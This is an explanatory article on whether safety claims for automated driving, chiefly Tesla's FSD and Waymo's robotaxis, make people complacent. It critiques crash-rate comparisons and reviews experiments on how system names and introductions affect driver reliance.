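# Complacency induced by claims that automated driving is safer than human driving

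## Automated driving, safety claims and what complacency means

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to steer a road vehicle and control its speed, either under a person's supervision or with nobody at the wheel. Companies that build these systems often say the systems crash less than human drivers do. Such claims may make people complacent, meaning that they watch the systems too little. For example, a driver might look away from the road, or a regulator might stop asking for crash data. Researchers disagree with some of the companies about the statistics behind the claims, and how the claims affect behaviour is a separate question.

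Most of the debate involves two American companies, Tesla and Waymo. Tesla, an electric carmaker, sells its car owners Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives the car while the owner must keep watching the road. Its older and simpler system, Autopilot, is meant for highways. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in robotaxis with no driver and operated in 11 US metropolitan areas according to Reuters (2026). Tesla also runs a small robotaxi service in Texas, where some cars still carried a human safety monitor in May 2026, so Tesla's name covers both supervised and driverless cars.

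### What the human must do

The usual vocabulary for automated driving comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by SAE International, an association of engineers. It has six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation on any road a person could manage). The levels differ in how they divide the work between person and machine, including steering and speed control, noticing and responding to hazards, and coping when the system fails or reaches its limits.

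In driver assistance (Level 2), the system steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches, and the human does the rest. The driver looks out for hazards, checks that the car is responding properly to them, corrects it when it is not, and resumes control at once if necessary. This last step is a takeover. No alert need come first. In Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a chapter of the owner's manual, the company warns that the car can swerve suddenly even when conditions look normal. Tesla also tells owners there that silence from the driver-monitoring system does not mean they may stop attending. (SAE's own name for Level 2 is "partial driving automation", and it keeps "driver assistance" for Level 1, but carmakers commonly use the phrase for Level 2 as well.)

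In driverless operation (Level 4), the system does all the driving and handles its own failures, if necessary by bringing the car to a safe stop. Anyone on board is a passenger with nothing to supervise. People elsewhere may still help, which is called remote assistance. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops before an object in its lane. A remote employee looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to go ahead. The employee supplies information while the software continues to steer. Level 3 lies in between. The system drives and the person may stop watching, but must respond when the car signals that it needs help.

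An automation level describes the role the maker intends for the human, regardless of how capable the software is. Tesla relies on this point in its *Article 39* dashboard, the safety case it prepared for European regulators, arguing that FSD may handle complex city streets and still belong at Level 2 because the company expects the driver to supervise. The driver's duty therefore stays the same as the software improves, though the driver has to act on it less often. Tesla intends to lift this duty eventually. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the company now aims to allow unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, within its robotaxi areas. Waymo doubts that gradually improving driver assistance is the right route to full self-driving and calls it a "false summit", as Lambert (2026) reported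 in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*.

Each system also has an operational design domain, SAE's term for the roads, places, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. The domain can be very narrow. One SAE example is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A Level 4 system must not start outside its domain and must stop safely if it is about to leave. At Level 2 the driver has to judge whether the system suits the road, and Tesla tells owners that they can use FSD on any type of roadway. The domain also matters for crash statistics, because a robotaxi that never drives on snowy mountain roads has no safety record there.

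### Three safety claims

"Safer than a human driver" can mean at least three things:

- The system-alone claim: the automated system, with no help from a person, drives more safely than a person does.
- The supervised-driving claim: a person who supervises the system has fewer crashes than a person who drives without it.
- The same-places claim: the system has fewer crashes per mile than the average driver has in the same places.

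Tesla's executives have worded their safety claims as if the system drove alone. In July 2025 the chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, spoke to investors of "a car on FSD being 10x safer", and the board's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the figure that November. Those cars had supervising drivers, so Tesla was in effect comparing one average human with another who was using FSD, as traffic-safety researchers pointed out to Reuters. Waymo has more recently made a claim nearly as broad, describing its system as "better than humans at avoiding crashes that result in injuries". Waymo's cars do drive alone, and the company limits the claim, one sentence earlier, to the places where it operates. Neither company has data to support the system-alone claim for every road that people drive.

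Tesla makes the supervised-driving claim on its product page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, where it promises that FSD "keeps you safer with 7x fewer major and minor collisions". By November 2026 Tesla was advertising 9x fewer major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by the pseudonymous blogger Motorhead (2026). In its European safety case, Tesla attributes the low collision rates to the whole arrangement, including the driver's ability to take over and the cameras that check whether the driver is paying attention. Tesla also warns owners on the product page, "Do not become complacent."

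Waymo's main published comparison is limited to the cities where it operates. Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in those cities. These qualifications are easily lost. The headline of Carscoops' news report *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) compares the cars simply with "humans", omitting both the cities and the average driver.

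A little arithmetic explains why it is risky to confuse supervised driving with the system alone. If drivers prevent some share of the crashes that the software would otherwise have, then, leaving aside crashes that the drivers themselves cause:

crash rate under supervision = crash rate of the system alone × (1 − share of crashes that the driver prevents)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people driving without the system crash once every 500,000 miles, that the system alone would crash once every 50,000, and that attentive supervisors prevent 95% of its crashes. Supervised driving then produces one crash per million miles, half the human rate, although the system alone would crash ten times as often as a person. Now suppose drivers hear that supervised driving is "safer than a human", take this to mean that the system alone is safer, relax, and prevent only 80% of its crashes. The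 supervised rate rises to one crash per 250,000 miles, double the human rate, so the claim is no longer true even though the software has not changed.

Outsiders cannot tell from collision counts how much drivers contribute to avoiding crashes. Former Tesla employees who reviewed video from customers' cars described to Reuters clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised pedestrians in a crosswalk. Reuters did not see the clips. If the descriptions are right, each of those interventions counts in a collision rate only as distance driven without a crash.

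Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has nonetheless suggested that such a record could justify letting drivers be less attentive. He told shareholders in November 2025 that the company would look closely at its safety statistics and then, within a month or two, let people text while FSD drove. Six months later, Tesla had not done so. A good enough system would justify letting drivers text, but the evidence that it was good enough would have to come from driving in which nobody was ready to step in.

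The same confusion affects the marketing of FSD to older people. In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses the system for errands and family visits, and Musk has written that Tesla self-driving "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, contrasts these statements with Tesla's requirement that drivers stay attentive. Brian White, a lawyer who represents people injured in crashes, told her that those who would gain most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one. White has an interest in the matter, but his point holds, because a driver with failing eyesight needs the system to be safer without supervision, and Tesla's statistics could support only the claim that supervised driving is safer.

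### Trust, reliance and complacency

Trust is a person's belief that the system will do its job. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a review by psychologists and engineers, reports that most researchers follow John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as an attitude towards something a person depends on when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does because of that trust, such as looking away from the road. Researchers can observe reliance directly but have to infer trust. People begin to trust a system before they use it, based on what they hear from the media and acquaintances. This is how a company's safety claim could affect a driver's behaviour. Experience with the car then strengthens or corrects the first impression.

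Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its actual chance of failure warrants. The term came from aviation, where it described crews who stopped checking their automatic equipment closely because it had worked so far. Some researchers use it as a synonym for too much trust, and the concept is disputed, but defining it in terms of monitoring gives investigators something to measure. How much monitoring is enough depends on how often the system fails, how much harm a failure would do, and how much time is left to correct it. Monitoring does not have to be constant, since, as SAE International notes, drivers of ordinary cars glance at signs and radios and still drive competently.

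Misuse is using a system in a way that its maker's instructions forbid. It often occurs with complacency. Lambert (2026), in *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*, described a video Musk had shared of a 98-year-old man who says he does not watch the road while FSD drives, which is both misuse and complacency. But a driver who uses a freeway-only system in a town and watches it intently is misusing it without being complacent. Another driver may be complacent while facing forward with both hands on the wheel, thinking about dinner and breaking no rule that a camera could detect.

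Confidence in an automated system is reasonable when people rely on it only as much as its dependability in that situation justifies. Researchers call this calibrated trust. A robotaxi passenger who reads a book is doing nothing wrong, because the passenger has no part in the driving. More suspicion is not always better, since a person who refuses to use a dependable system loses whatever protection it offers. The absence of a crash is weak evidence of whether someone's reliance was reasonable, because a person who watches films behind the wheel for a year without an accident may only have been lucky.

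A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong in a kind of situation that can recur. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has investigated two possible failure modes in FSD, running red lights and failing when fog or sun glare reduces visibility. SAE's narrower term "system failure" covers malfunctions such as a broken camera but excludes a driver-assistance system's momentary lapses when they result from the limits of its design. Here, "failure mode" includes both malfunctions and these lapses, because a supervising driver has to catch both.

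### Who can become complacent

Complacency is most obviously a risk for the driver supervising the system. Tesla's European safety case reports that in over 90% of lane changes that FSD began, the driver made at least one relevant check, of a mirror, a side window or the screen, before the car reached the lane line. It concludes that FSD "does not induce complacency" during such manoeuvres. The evidence is thin for so general a conclusion, because it comes from Tesla's engineering vehicles in Europe and is a poor guide to how an ordinary owner behaves after a year of commuting with the system.

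A remote assistant can be complacent in a similar way, by approving the car's request to proceed without really examining the picture. Companies, regulators and the public do not watch the road, so for them complacency has the extended sense of looking less hard for faults, or asking for less proof, than the risk warrants. This kind of complacency can be hard to recognise. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that FSD clips regularly showed speeding and that engineers treated it as a low priority. If this is true, the company had noticed the fault and chosen to tolerate it, which is a different failing from not looking for it.

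Regulators' responses have also been mixed. When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims, the agency referred the question to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment on the statistics. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had independently evaluated the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). Yet NHTSA had four open investigations into FSD and Autopilot at the time. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reported that the transport agency in Sweden, where Tesla was seeking approval, promised to "look behind headline figures". For the public, including pedestrians and cyclists who share the streets with these cars, complacency would mean accepting such figures without asking what they compare.

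Whether the claims make people less watchful is a separate question from whether the averages hide failures that people would avoid, because a sound statistic could still make drivers careless and a misleading one might not affect their attention.

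## How Tesla compares supervised driving with human driving

Tesla compares cars using FSD with all vehicles on US roads, and separately with Teslas that people drive themselves. The comparison with all vehicles produces the advertised multiples of seven and nine. The gap is much smaller within Tesla's own fleet, where cars using FSD have roughly half as many major collisions per mile as manually driven ones, adjusted for road type. Both comparisons use data that the cars automatically send to Tesla.

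### Which miles and crashes count

Tesla counts the miles its customers' cars drive with FSD switched on. In February 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion such miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Until November 2025 the company's safety reports also included Autopilot, which people use mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer. That older method produced the claim of "10x safer". InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts* (2024) reported that Tesla claimed one crash per 7.08 million miles on Autopilot in the third quarter of 2024, against one per 670,000 miles nationwide.

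Tesla calls a collision "major" if an airbag or another single-use restraint fires. It calls a collision "minor" if no such restraint fires but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts collisions regardless of who was at fault. In an earlier edition of its safety report, Tesla noted that another vehicle had hit the Tesla from behind in more than 35% of Autopilot crashes.

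Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, to allow for drivers who notice a hazard and take over. NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system was on. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that a surprised driver can need much longer than five seconds to respond, so Tesla may be counting some crashes that FSD led to as manual driving. A 30-second window, however, would also include crashes unrelated to FSD. Tesla has not published the counts for both windows, which would show how much the choice matters.

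Tesla's count omits some crashes because they destroy the equipment that would have reported them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Manually driven Teslas lose data in the same way, so the missing crashes probably distort the comparison with other makes more than the comparison between supervised and manual driving in Teslas.

### The figure for human drivers

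For its "U.S. average", Tesla takes the federal estimate of miles travelled by all vehicles and divides it by the estimated number of vehicles involved in tow-away crashes. These are police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Many of them are too mild to set off an airbag, so Tesla applies a narrower definition of a crash to its own cars than to everyone else's.

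The same federal data include airbag deployments. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, used them to redo the comparison for Reuters, counting airbag crashes for both Tesla and the benchmark. Tesla's advantage fell from about tenfold to about threefold. Benedetti used the older figures that combined FSD and Autopilot, but Tesla kept the tow-away benchmark when it changed its method in November 2025. He also warned that threefold was not the true figure, because the comparison still had other flaws.

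Tesla compares its cars with a US average that includes much older vehicles. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and most carmakers added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring in the years between. A new car of almost any make would therefore compare well with the US average on safety. Tesla still uses the comparison to estimate that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. Researchers told Reuters that this estimate assumes Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

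In its published methodology, Tesla defends the tow-away sample as the closest match among the federal sources. A broader federal sample consists mostly of crashes that only damaged property, and the fatality database covers only fatal crashes. Tesla adds that many crashes go unreported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are unreported. This point is fair, though under-reporting probably matters less for crashes that need a tow truck. Neither argument explains why Tesla did not use the airbag counts.

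Tesla estimates some of the figures for human drivers using ratios from its own manually driven fleet. It does this because the federal sources do not divide crashes into highway and non-highway as Tesla does, and have no category matching its minor collisions. The claim of seven times fewer minor collisions therefore depends on the same tow-away number as the claim about major ones, and on the assumption that other drivers have minor and major crashes in the same proportion as Tesla owners.

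Koopman found a sign that Tesla's estimate of the average US vehicle's collision rate is inaccurate. Tesla offers its pre-2014 cars, which lack modern safety features, as a stand-in for that vehicle. For non-highway roads, Tesla's November 2025 report listed 776,000 miles between major collisions for those cars, but estimated 505,000 for the average vehicle.

### Road mix

Suppose that people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles on city streets, and that an automated system has exactly the same two rates. The system does 90% of its driving on motorways, and people do 30% of theirs there:

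system: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles

people: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 crashes per million miles

The system looks 58% safer and has prevented nothing.

Noah Goodall's *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023) examined Tesla's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021, in which the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot than with active safety features alone. The reports gave no breakdown by road type, so Goodall took the mix of roads from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Drivers in that study did 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of their manual miles. Goodall also used a national study of 3,500 drivers, which found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

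He then worked out what each crash rate would be if the cars had covered the national mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads. For Autopilot in the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figure was equivalent to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, and the adjustment has two steps:

freeway rate = 23.9 ÷ (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) = 22.3

adjusted rate = 22.3 × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) = 38.6

The manual rate rose only from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual drivers' mix of roads was already close to the national one. Autopilot's average advantage over all the quarters shrank from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters of 2019 Autopilot did worse than manual driving.

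Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, 47.5% were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of licensed US drivers, and fewer than 1% were under 25, the group that crashes most. Adjusting Tesla's crash rates to match the national age distribution raised them by about 11%. The adjustment affects Autopilot and manual driving alike, so it matters when comparing Teslas with the general public. Goodall could not make that comparison because Tesla had not defined clearly enough what it counted as a crash.

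His 10% figure is rough because he assumed that the national ratio of 2.01 holds for Tesla drivers and that a small group of cars, driven mostly around Boston, represents the whole fleet. A higher ratio would have eliminated Autopilot's advantage.

For FSD, Tesla has published the breakdown that Goodall lacked. Its European safety case gives major collisions by road type in North America from January to October 2025, for FSD and for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The bottom row of the table adds up Tesla's counts.

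| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual, major collisions per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | −61% |

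FSD has the lower rate on every type of road. If FSD had covered the same mix of roads as the manual drivers, its overall advantage would be about 48% instead of 61%. Road type therefore explains less than half of the difference, whereas it explains most of the difference for Autopilot.

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one, and it shows a much smaller advantage for FSD than the advertisements claim. Koopman calculated from the November 2025 report that FSD's advantage on highways was 5.9 times over the US average and 1.8 times over manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

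The mix of roads can also make Tesla's figures look worse. Motorhead found that FSD's distance between collisions had fallen, but also that city and other non-highway driving had risen from 36% of FSD miles in the November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 one. That shift would raise the overall crash rate even if the software had not changed, so the shorter distance does not prove that FSD has become worse. The advertised multiple nonetheless rose from seven to nine. If Motorhead is right about the distances, the increase must come from the human benchmark or from a change in which driving the multiple covers.

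### When drivers switch the system on

Drivers choose when to use FSD, and two trips on the same type of road can differ greatly in risk. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that they are "observational associations" that do not establish cause. If people turn the system off in a snowstorm or at a confusing junction, those miles and any crashes that follow count as manual driving. Goodall noted that drivers often disengaged Autopilot to change lanes or leave a freeway, which are riskier than staying in lane.

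The cars and drivers may also differ between the two groups. Tesla limits the FSD figures in the table to cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer, but does not limit the manual driving figures this way. Koopman adds that people who pay for FSD may be older than other Tesla owners, or may live where the roads are better.

Tesla's first European results have the same weakness. FSD had no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles between April 10 and July 26, 2026, while manually driven Teslas had 88 in 266.8 million, according to EVwire (2026). At the manual rate, FSD would have had about nine, so luck probably doesn't explain the difference. Plausible explanations include easier trips, alert drivers in their first months with a new system, and good software.

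Tesla has tested supervised driving on fixed routes in six European cities, so that drivers could not choose the easier miles. It ran more than 230,000 tests of particular situations, such as crosswalks and roundabouts, and reported no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. However, rare failures may not show up on roads that the company selected in advance.

### The driver's part in the result

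Even a perfectly matched comparison would test only the claim about supervised driving, because a collision rate does not measure how many crashes the software would have caused if the driver had not intervened.

Tesla's figure of one major collision every 5.3 million miles is consistent with very different crash rates for the software without a supervising driver. Assuming the supervising drivers cause none of these collisions, the software alone would crash every 2.65 million miles if drivers prevent half of its crashes, and every 265,000 miles if they prevent 95%.

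Records of takeovers would help separate the software's contribution from the driver's, especially with an estimate of what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Tesla tracks takeovers, and former employees told Reuters that two large screens in its Utah office displayed the miles between driver interventions. One said the number "would go up and down like the stock market". Tesla, by contrast, told European regulators that disengagements were becoming rarer while collision rates fell, and took this as evidence that FSD was becoming safer even as drivers relied on it more. Takeovers could become rarer because the software had improved or because drivers had stopped looking for reasons to intervene. A falling collision rate favours the first explanation, although complacency might not affect that rate until a situation arose that the software could not handle.

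### Comparing cars with and without the feature

Drivers choose when to switch a system on, which can bias comparisons between driving with and without it. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing all crashes of cars that have the system, whether or not it was in use, with crashes of cars that lack it. In January 2017, when NHTSA closed an investigation into a fatal Autopilot crash, it compared Teslas before and after they received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. It reported that crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. Tesla publicly cited the figure as evidence of Autopilot's safety.

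Quality Control Systems, a small statistical consultancy, sued for the underlying data and published its re-analysis in 2019. Many of the 43,781 cars had gaps in their mileage records around the date when they received Autosteer. NHTSA had left out the miles driven in those gaps, which made the crash rate before Autosteer look too high. Only 5,714 cars had complete records, and among them the rate of airbag crashes rose by 59% after they received Autosteer. Tesla objected that the firm had excluded most of the cars. That objection is a good reason not to conclude that Autosteer caused crashes, but it does not support the 40% figure, which depended on leaving out the missing miles. NHTSA had already said in 2018 that its comparison was "cursory" and had not assessed whether Autosteer was effective.

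The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, have made similar comparisons for other carmakers. In 2024 they released studies of police-reported crashes and insurance claims involving BMW and Nissan vehicles. Crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking brought clear benefits, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that adding partial automation reduced crashes or claims further. IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature and not a safety technology.

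Studies like these can miss a real effect, because most cars are driven mostly with the system off. In one study that Goodall cites, Cadillac drivers used the company's hands-free system, Super Cruise, for about a quarter of their miles. Even if such a system halved crashes while it was on, the car's total would fall by only about an eighth, or less if those miles were already safer than the rest. The BMW and Nissan systems are also simpler than FSD. The insurers' findings are therefore good evidence against assuming that partial automation prevents crashes, but weaker evidence about FSD.

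### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of each car who could intervene, and other staff watching remotely, so its first seven months could not show how the software performs without human supervision. By mid-January 2026 the cars had been in 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, about one every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) compared this with a figure from Tesla's own safety report, one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average driver. By that comparison, the robotaxis crashed about four times as often.

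That comparison is no better matched than Tesla's. The robotaxi crashes that companies must report to NHTSA may include some too slight to meet Tesla's definition of a minor collision, and driving on Austin's streets is harder than average American driving, which includes highways. Both differences make the robotaxis look worse, but the monitors make the software look better because any crash they prevented isn't counted.

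Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. Through September, Motorhead counted 24 crashes without a monitor and 19 with one, and put the driverless distance at nearly 2 million miles. That is about one driverless crash every 83,000 miles, though with so few crashes the true figure could plausibly be from 56,000 to 130,000. Three of the 43 crashes injured someone, two of them badly enough to need hospital treatment. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but without monthly mileage it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from extra driving. Motorhead claims in its headline that Tesla's cars have become less safe than humans. Supporting that claim for the robotaxis would require a human benchmark for the same streets and the same severity of crash, as in Waymo's own comparison.

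In five of the 43 crashes, a remote operator was steering the robotaxi rather than only assisting it, according to Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Two of the five happened before the monitors left. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took control. Tesla still reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five.

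## How names and introductions change what drivers expect

Researchers have tested how the name of a driver-assistance system and the way it is introduced affect what drivers believe and do. There is much less evidence on how crash statistics affect drivers, so the argument that safety claims make them careless relies largely on inference from the experiments on names and introductions.

### What people infer from a name

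*What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring association AAA, found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves, which none of them could do. AAA also tested four cars with such systems on a closed course. When the car in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary vehicle, three of the four needed the driver to step in to avoid a crash.

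The 40% figure alone does not show that AAA was right to blame the names, because people might have expected just as much of a system with a plainer name. Studies that compare names are better evidence, and *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) cites two. In 2018 the psychologist Michael Nees reported that people associated "Autopilot" with more automation than the names of other Level 2 systems. The IIHS study, which Teoh published in 2020, compared five names and found that people were more likely to think various activities other than driving would be safe with a system called Autopilot than with the others.

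These are opinions about what would be safe, and people may behave differently in a moving car. Christopher Hart, a member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, worried in 2017 that the word "autopilot" might lead drivers to stop watching the road altogether. Researchers had to put people behind the wheel to find out whether an upbeat name and introduction have this effect.

### AutonoDrive and DriveAssist

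Singer and Jenness, of the research company Westat, ran such an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, who were 47 years old on average and had never used a Level 2 system. Everyone drove the same Cadillac, with its badges covered, and used its Super Cruise system, which steers and controls speed on mapped highways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel, but a camera checks that they are facing the road.

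For half the drivers, the system was called "AutonoDrive", and the materials stressed its abilities and how much work it saved the driver. For the other half, it was called "DriveAssist", and the materials stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Within each half, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video, and a third rode with a researcher who demonstrated the system on a highway.

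Both versions contained the important safety information and nothing false, but they differed in emphasis and manner. In the AutonoDrive video, the narrator was energetic except when he read the limitations quickly in a flat voice, and the driver smiled with her hands behind her head. In the DriveAssist video, the narrator was neutral and the driver kept her hands in her lap near the wheel.

After the introduction, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly described their role. They knew they could take their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, but had to watch the road and be ready to act at any moment. Almost nobody made the mistake that Hart feared, but the two groups had different beliefs about what the car could handle.

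Singer and Jenness asked whether the system would control the car's speed and keep it in its lane without help in 18 driving situations. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that it would in seven of them, including at a tollbooth with a 10 mph speed limit, where the system would not slow down. The researchers also asked whether the car would act to avoid a crash in eight situations, such as when a deer was walking towards the lane. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that it would in all eight. Fifteen of the 26 questions therefore showed a significant difference, compared with about one expected by chance.

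The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat, talk on a handheld phone or drive faster than usual while using the system. Evidently, people can know they must watch the road and still think it is fairly safe not to.

### After the drive

The drivers then used the system for about 31 miles on a quiet Maryland highway, in dry daylight, with a researcher in the passenger seat. When they answered the same questions afterwards, the groups differed on three of the eight possible collisions instead of all eight. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist group had become significantly more confident about five of the eight, while the AutonoDrive group's answers had not changed significantly.

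In several cases the added confidence was mistaken. Before driving, 27% of the DriveAssist group thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if the driver had set too high a speed. After driving, 62% thought so, although it would not. The route had given them few chances to test such beliefs, and Singer and Jenness suggest that a pleasant drive improved their general opinion of the system.

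An earlier experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013), which Singer and Jenness also describe, was more reassuring. It gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead: an accurate one, one that left out possible problems, or one that added problems that did not exist. Over three simulated drives, all three groups' beliefs became more accurate, and the people whose description had left out problems ended up trusting the system least. Drivers can therefore correct an exaggerated first impression if they encounter the system's failures, but on an easy highway they may not encounter any for a long time.

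The introductions also affected where the drivers kept their hands and feet, which Singer and Jenness recorded from four two-minute stretches of video per drive. The table gives their main results and some answers from the questionnaires. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the introduction had no effect.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive | p-value |
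|---|---|---|---|
| Knew before driving that the system needs visible lane lines | 96% | 76% | 0.011 |
| Knew after driving that it does not respond to cars alongside | 84% | 44% | below 0.05 |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 61% | 81% | 0.028 |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, all stretches | 77% | 88% | 0.014 |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all stretches | 54% | 70% | 0.013 |
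| Took more than 5 seconds to resume control | 6% | 23% | not reported |
| Thought the name made the system sound too capable | 11% | 42% | 0.002 |

The position of a driver's hands and feet is only indirect evidence of attention. Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and a driver with folded arms may be watching the road closely. Singer and Jenness did not report where the drivers looked. Their results show greater reliance on the system but do not establish complacency.

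The best test of readiness came near the end of the outward journey, when the car reached the edge of the area where Super Cruise works. The system handed back control without advance notice, beeping and flashing a red light on the steering wheel. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to grasp the wheel, and the slowest took 12. More drivers in the AutonoDrive group were very slow, as the table shows, but Singer and Jenness found no significant effect of the introduction when they tested for one using a four-second limit (p = 0.22). The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) reports the slow responses in its fact sheet of the same title but doesn't mention that this result was not significant.

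The handover was also an imperfect test. The researcher in the passenger seat told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut short the longest delays, and some drivers may have been waiting for the instruction. The road was fairly straight and there were no hazards nearby. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an upbeat introduction makes people slower to take over in an emergency.

How drivers learned about the system had a clearer effect on their response. Those who had ridden along for a demonstration were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds (p = 0.043). They also kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who read the booklet and 49% for those who watched the video. Seeing the system drive well on a real road may have been more reassuring than the booklet or the video.

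Singer and Jenness could not tell how much the name itself mattered, because the two introductions also differed in wording, pictures and tone of voice. They found that 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was. They suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise it as misleading. That is possible, but they compared whole groups, so the people who thought the name was misleading may not have been the ones who overestimated the system.

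In one respect, the experiment may understate the problem outside the laboratory, because every participant received complete and accurate information and many buyers do not. Singer and Jenness cite a study in which researchers, without revealing their purpose, interviewed salespeople for six car brands in the Boston area. Many of the salespeople described safety-critical systems inadequately or wrongly.

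### Raising and lowering trust

Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler found much larger effects in *Introduction Matters* (2018), a simulator experiment with 40 people in Germany. They simulated a Level 3 system, which allows drivers to look away until the car signals them to take over. Before a 17-minute highway drive, one group received an introduction meant to promote trust in the system, and the other received one meant to lower it.

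According to FAAC's *Driver Research*, an article from a simulator company, both groups watched an introductory video about how automated driving works, but the trust-lowered group's version ended with a person having to take over. That group also read that a takeover was possible at any time, while the trust-promoted group read that it was possible but unlikely. Both groups then practised a takeover. The trust-promoted group did so on an empty road, while the trust-lowered group had to avoid a broken-down car at short notice.

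The researchers gave the drivers a side task during the main drive and tracked their eyes. Reported trust differed moderately between the groups. The trust-promoted group spent less time looking at the road and the instruments, and more time on the side task. Individual drivers who reported more trust also tended to watch the road less.

In the one situation where drivers had to take over to avoid a collision, the trust-promoted group took 1.15 seconds longer on average than the trust-lowered group, and their minimum time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six drivers in the trust-promoted group (30%, which implies 20 people per group) hit the obstacle, and nobody in the trust-lowered group did. If the introductions had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The difference is unlikely to be luck, but its size is very uncertain.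 With only 20 people, the true collision rate for drivers in the trust-promoted condition could plausibly be between 12% and 54%.

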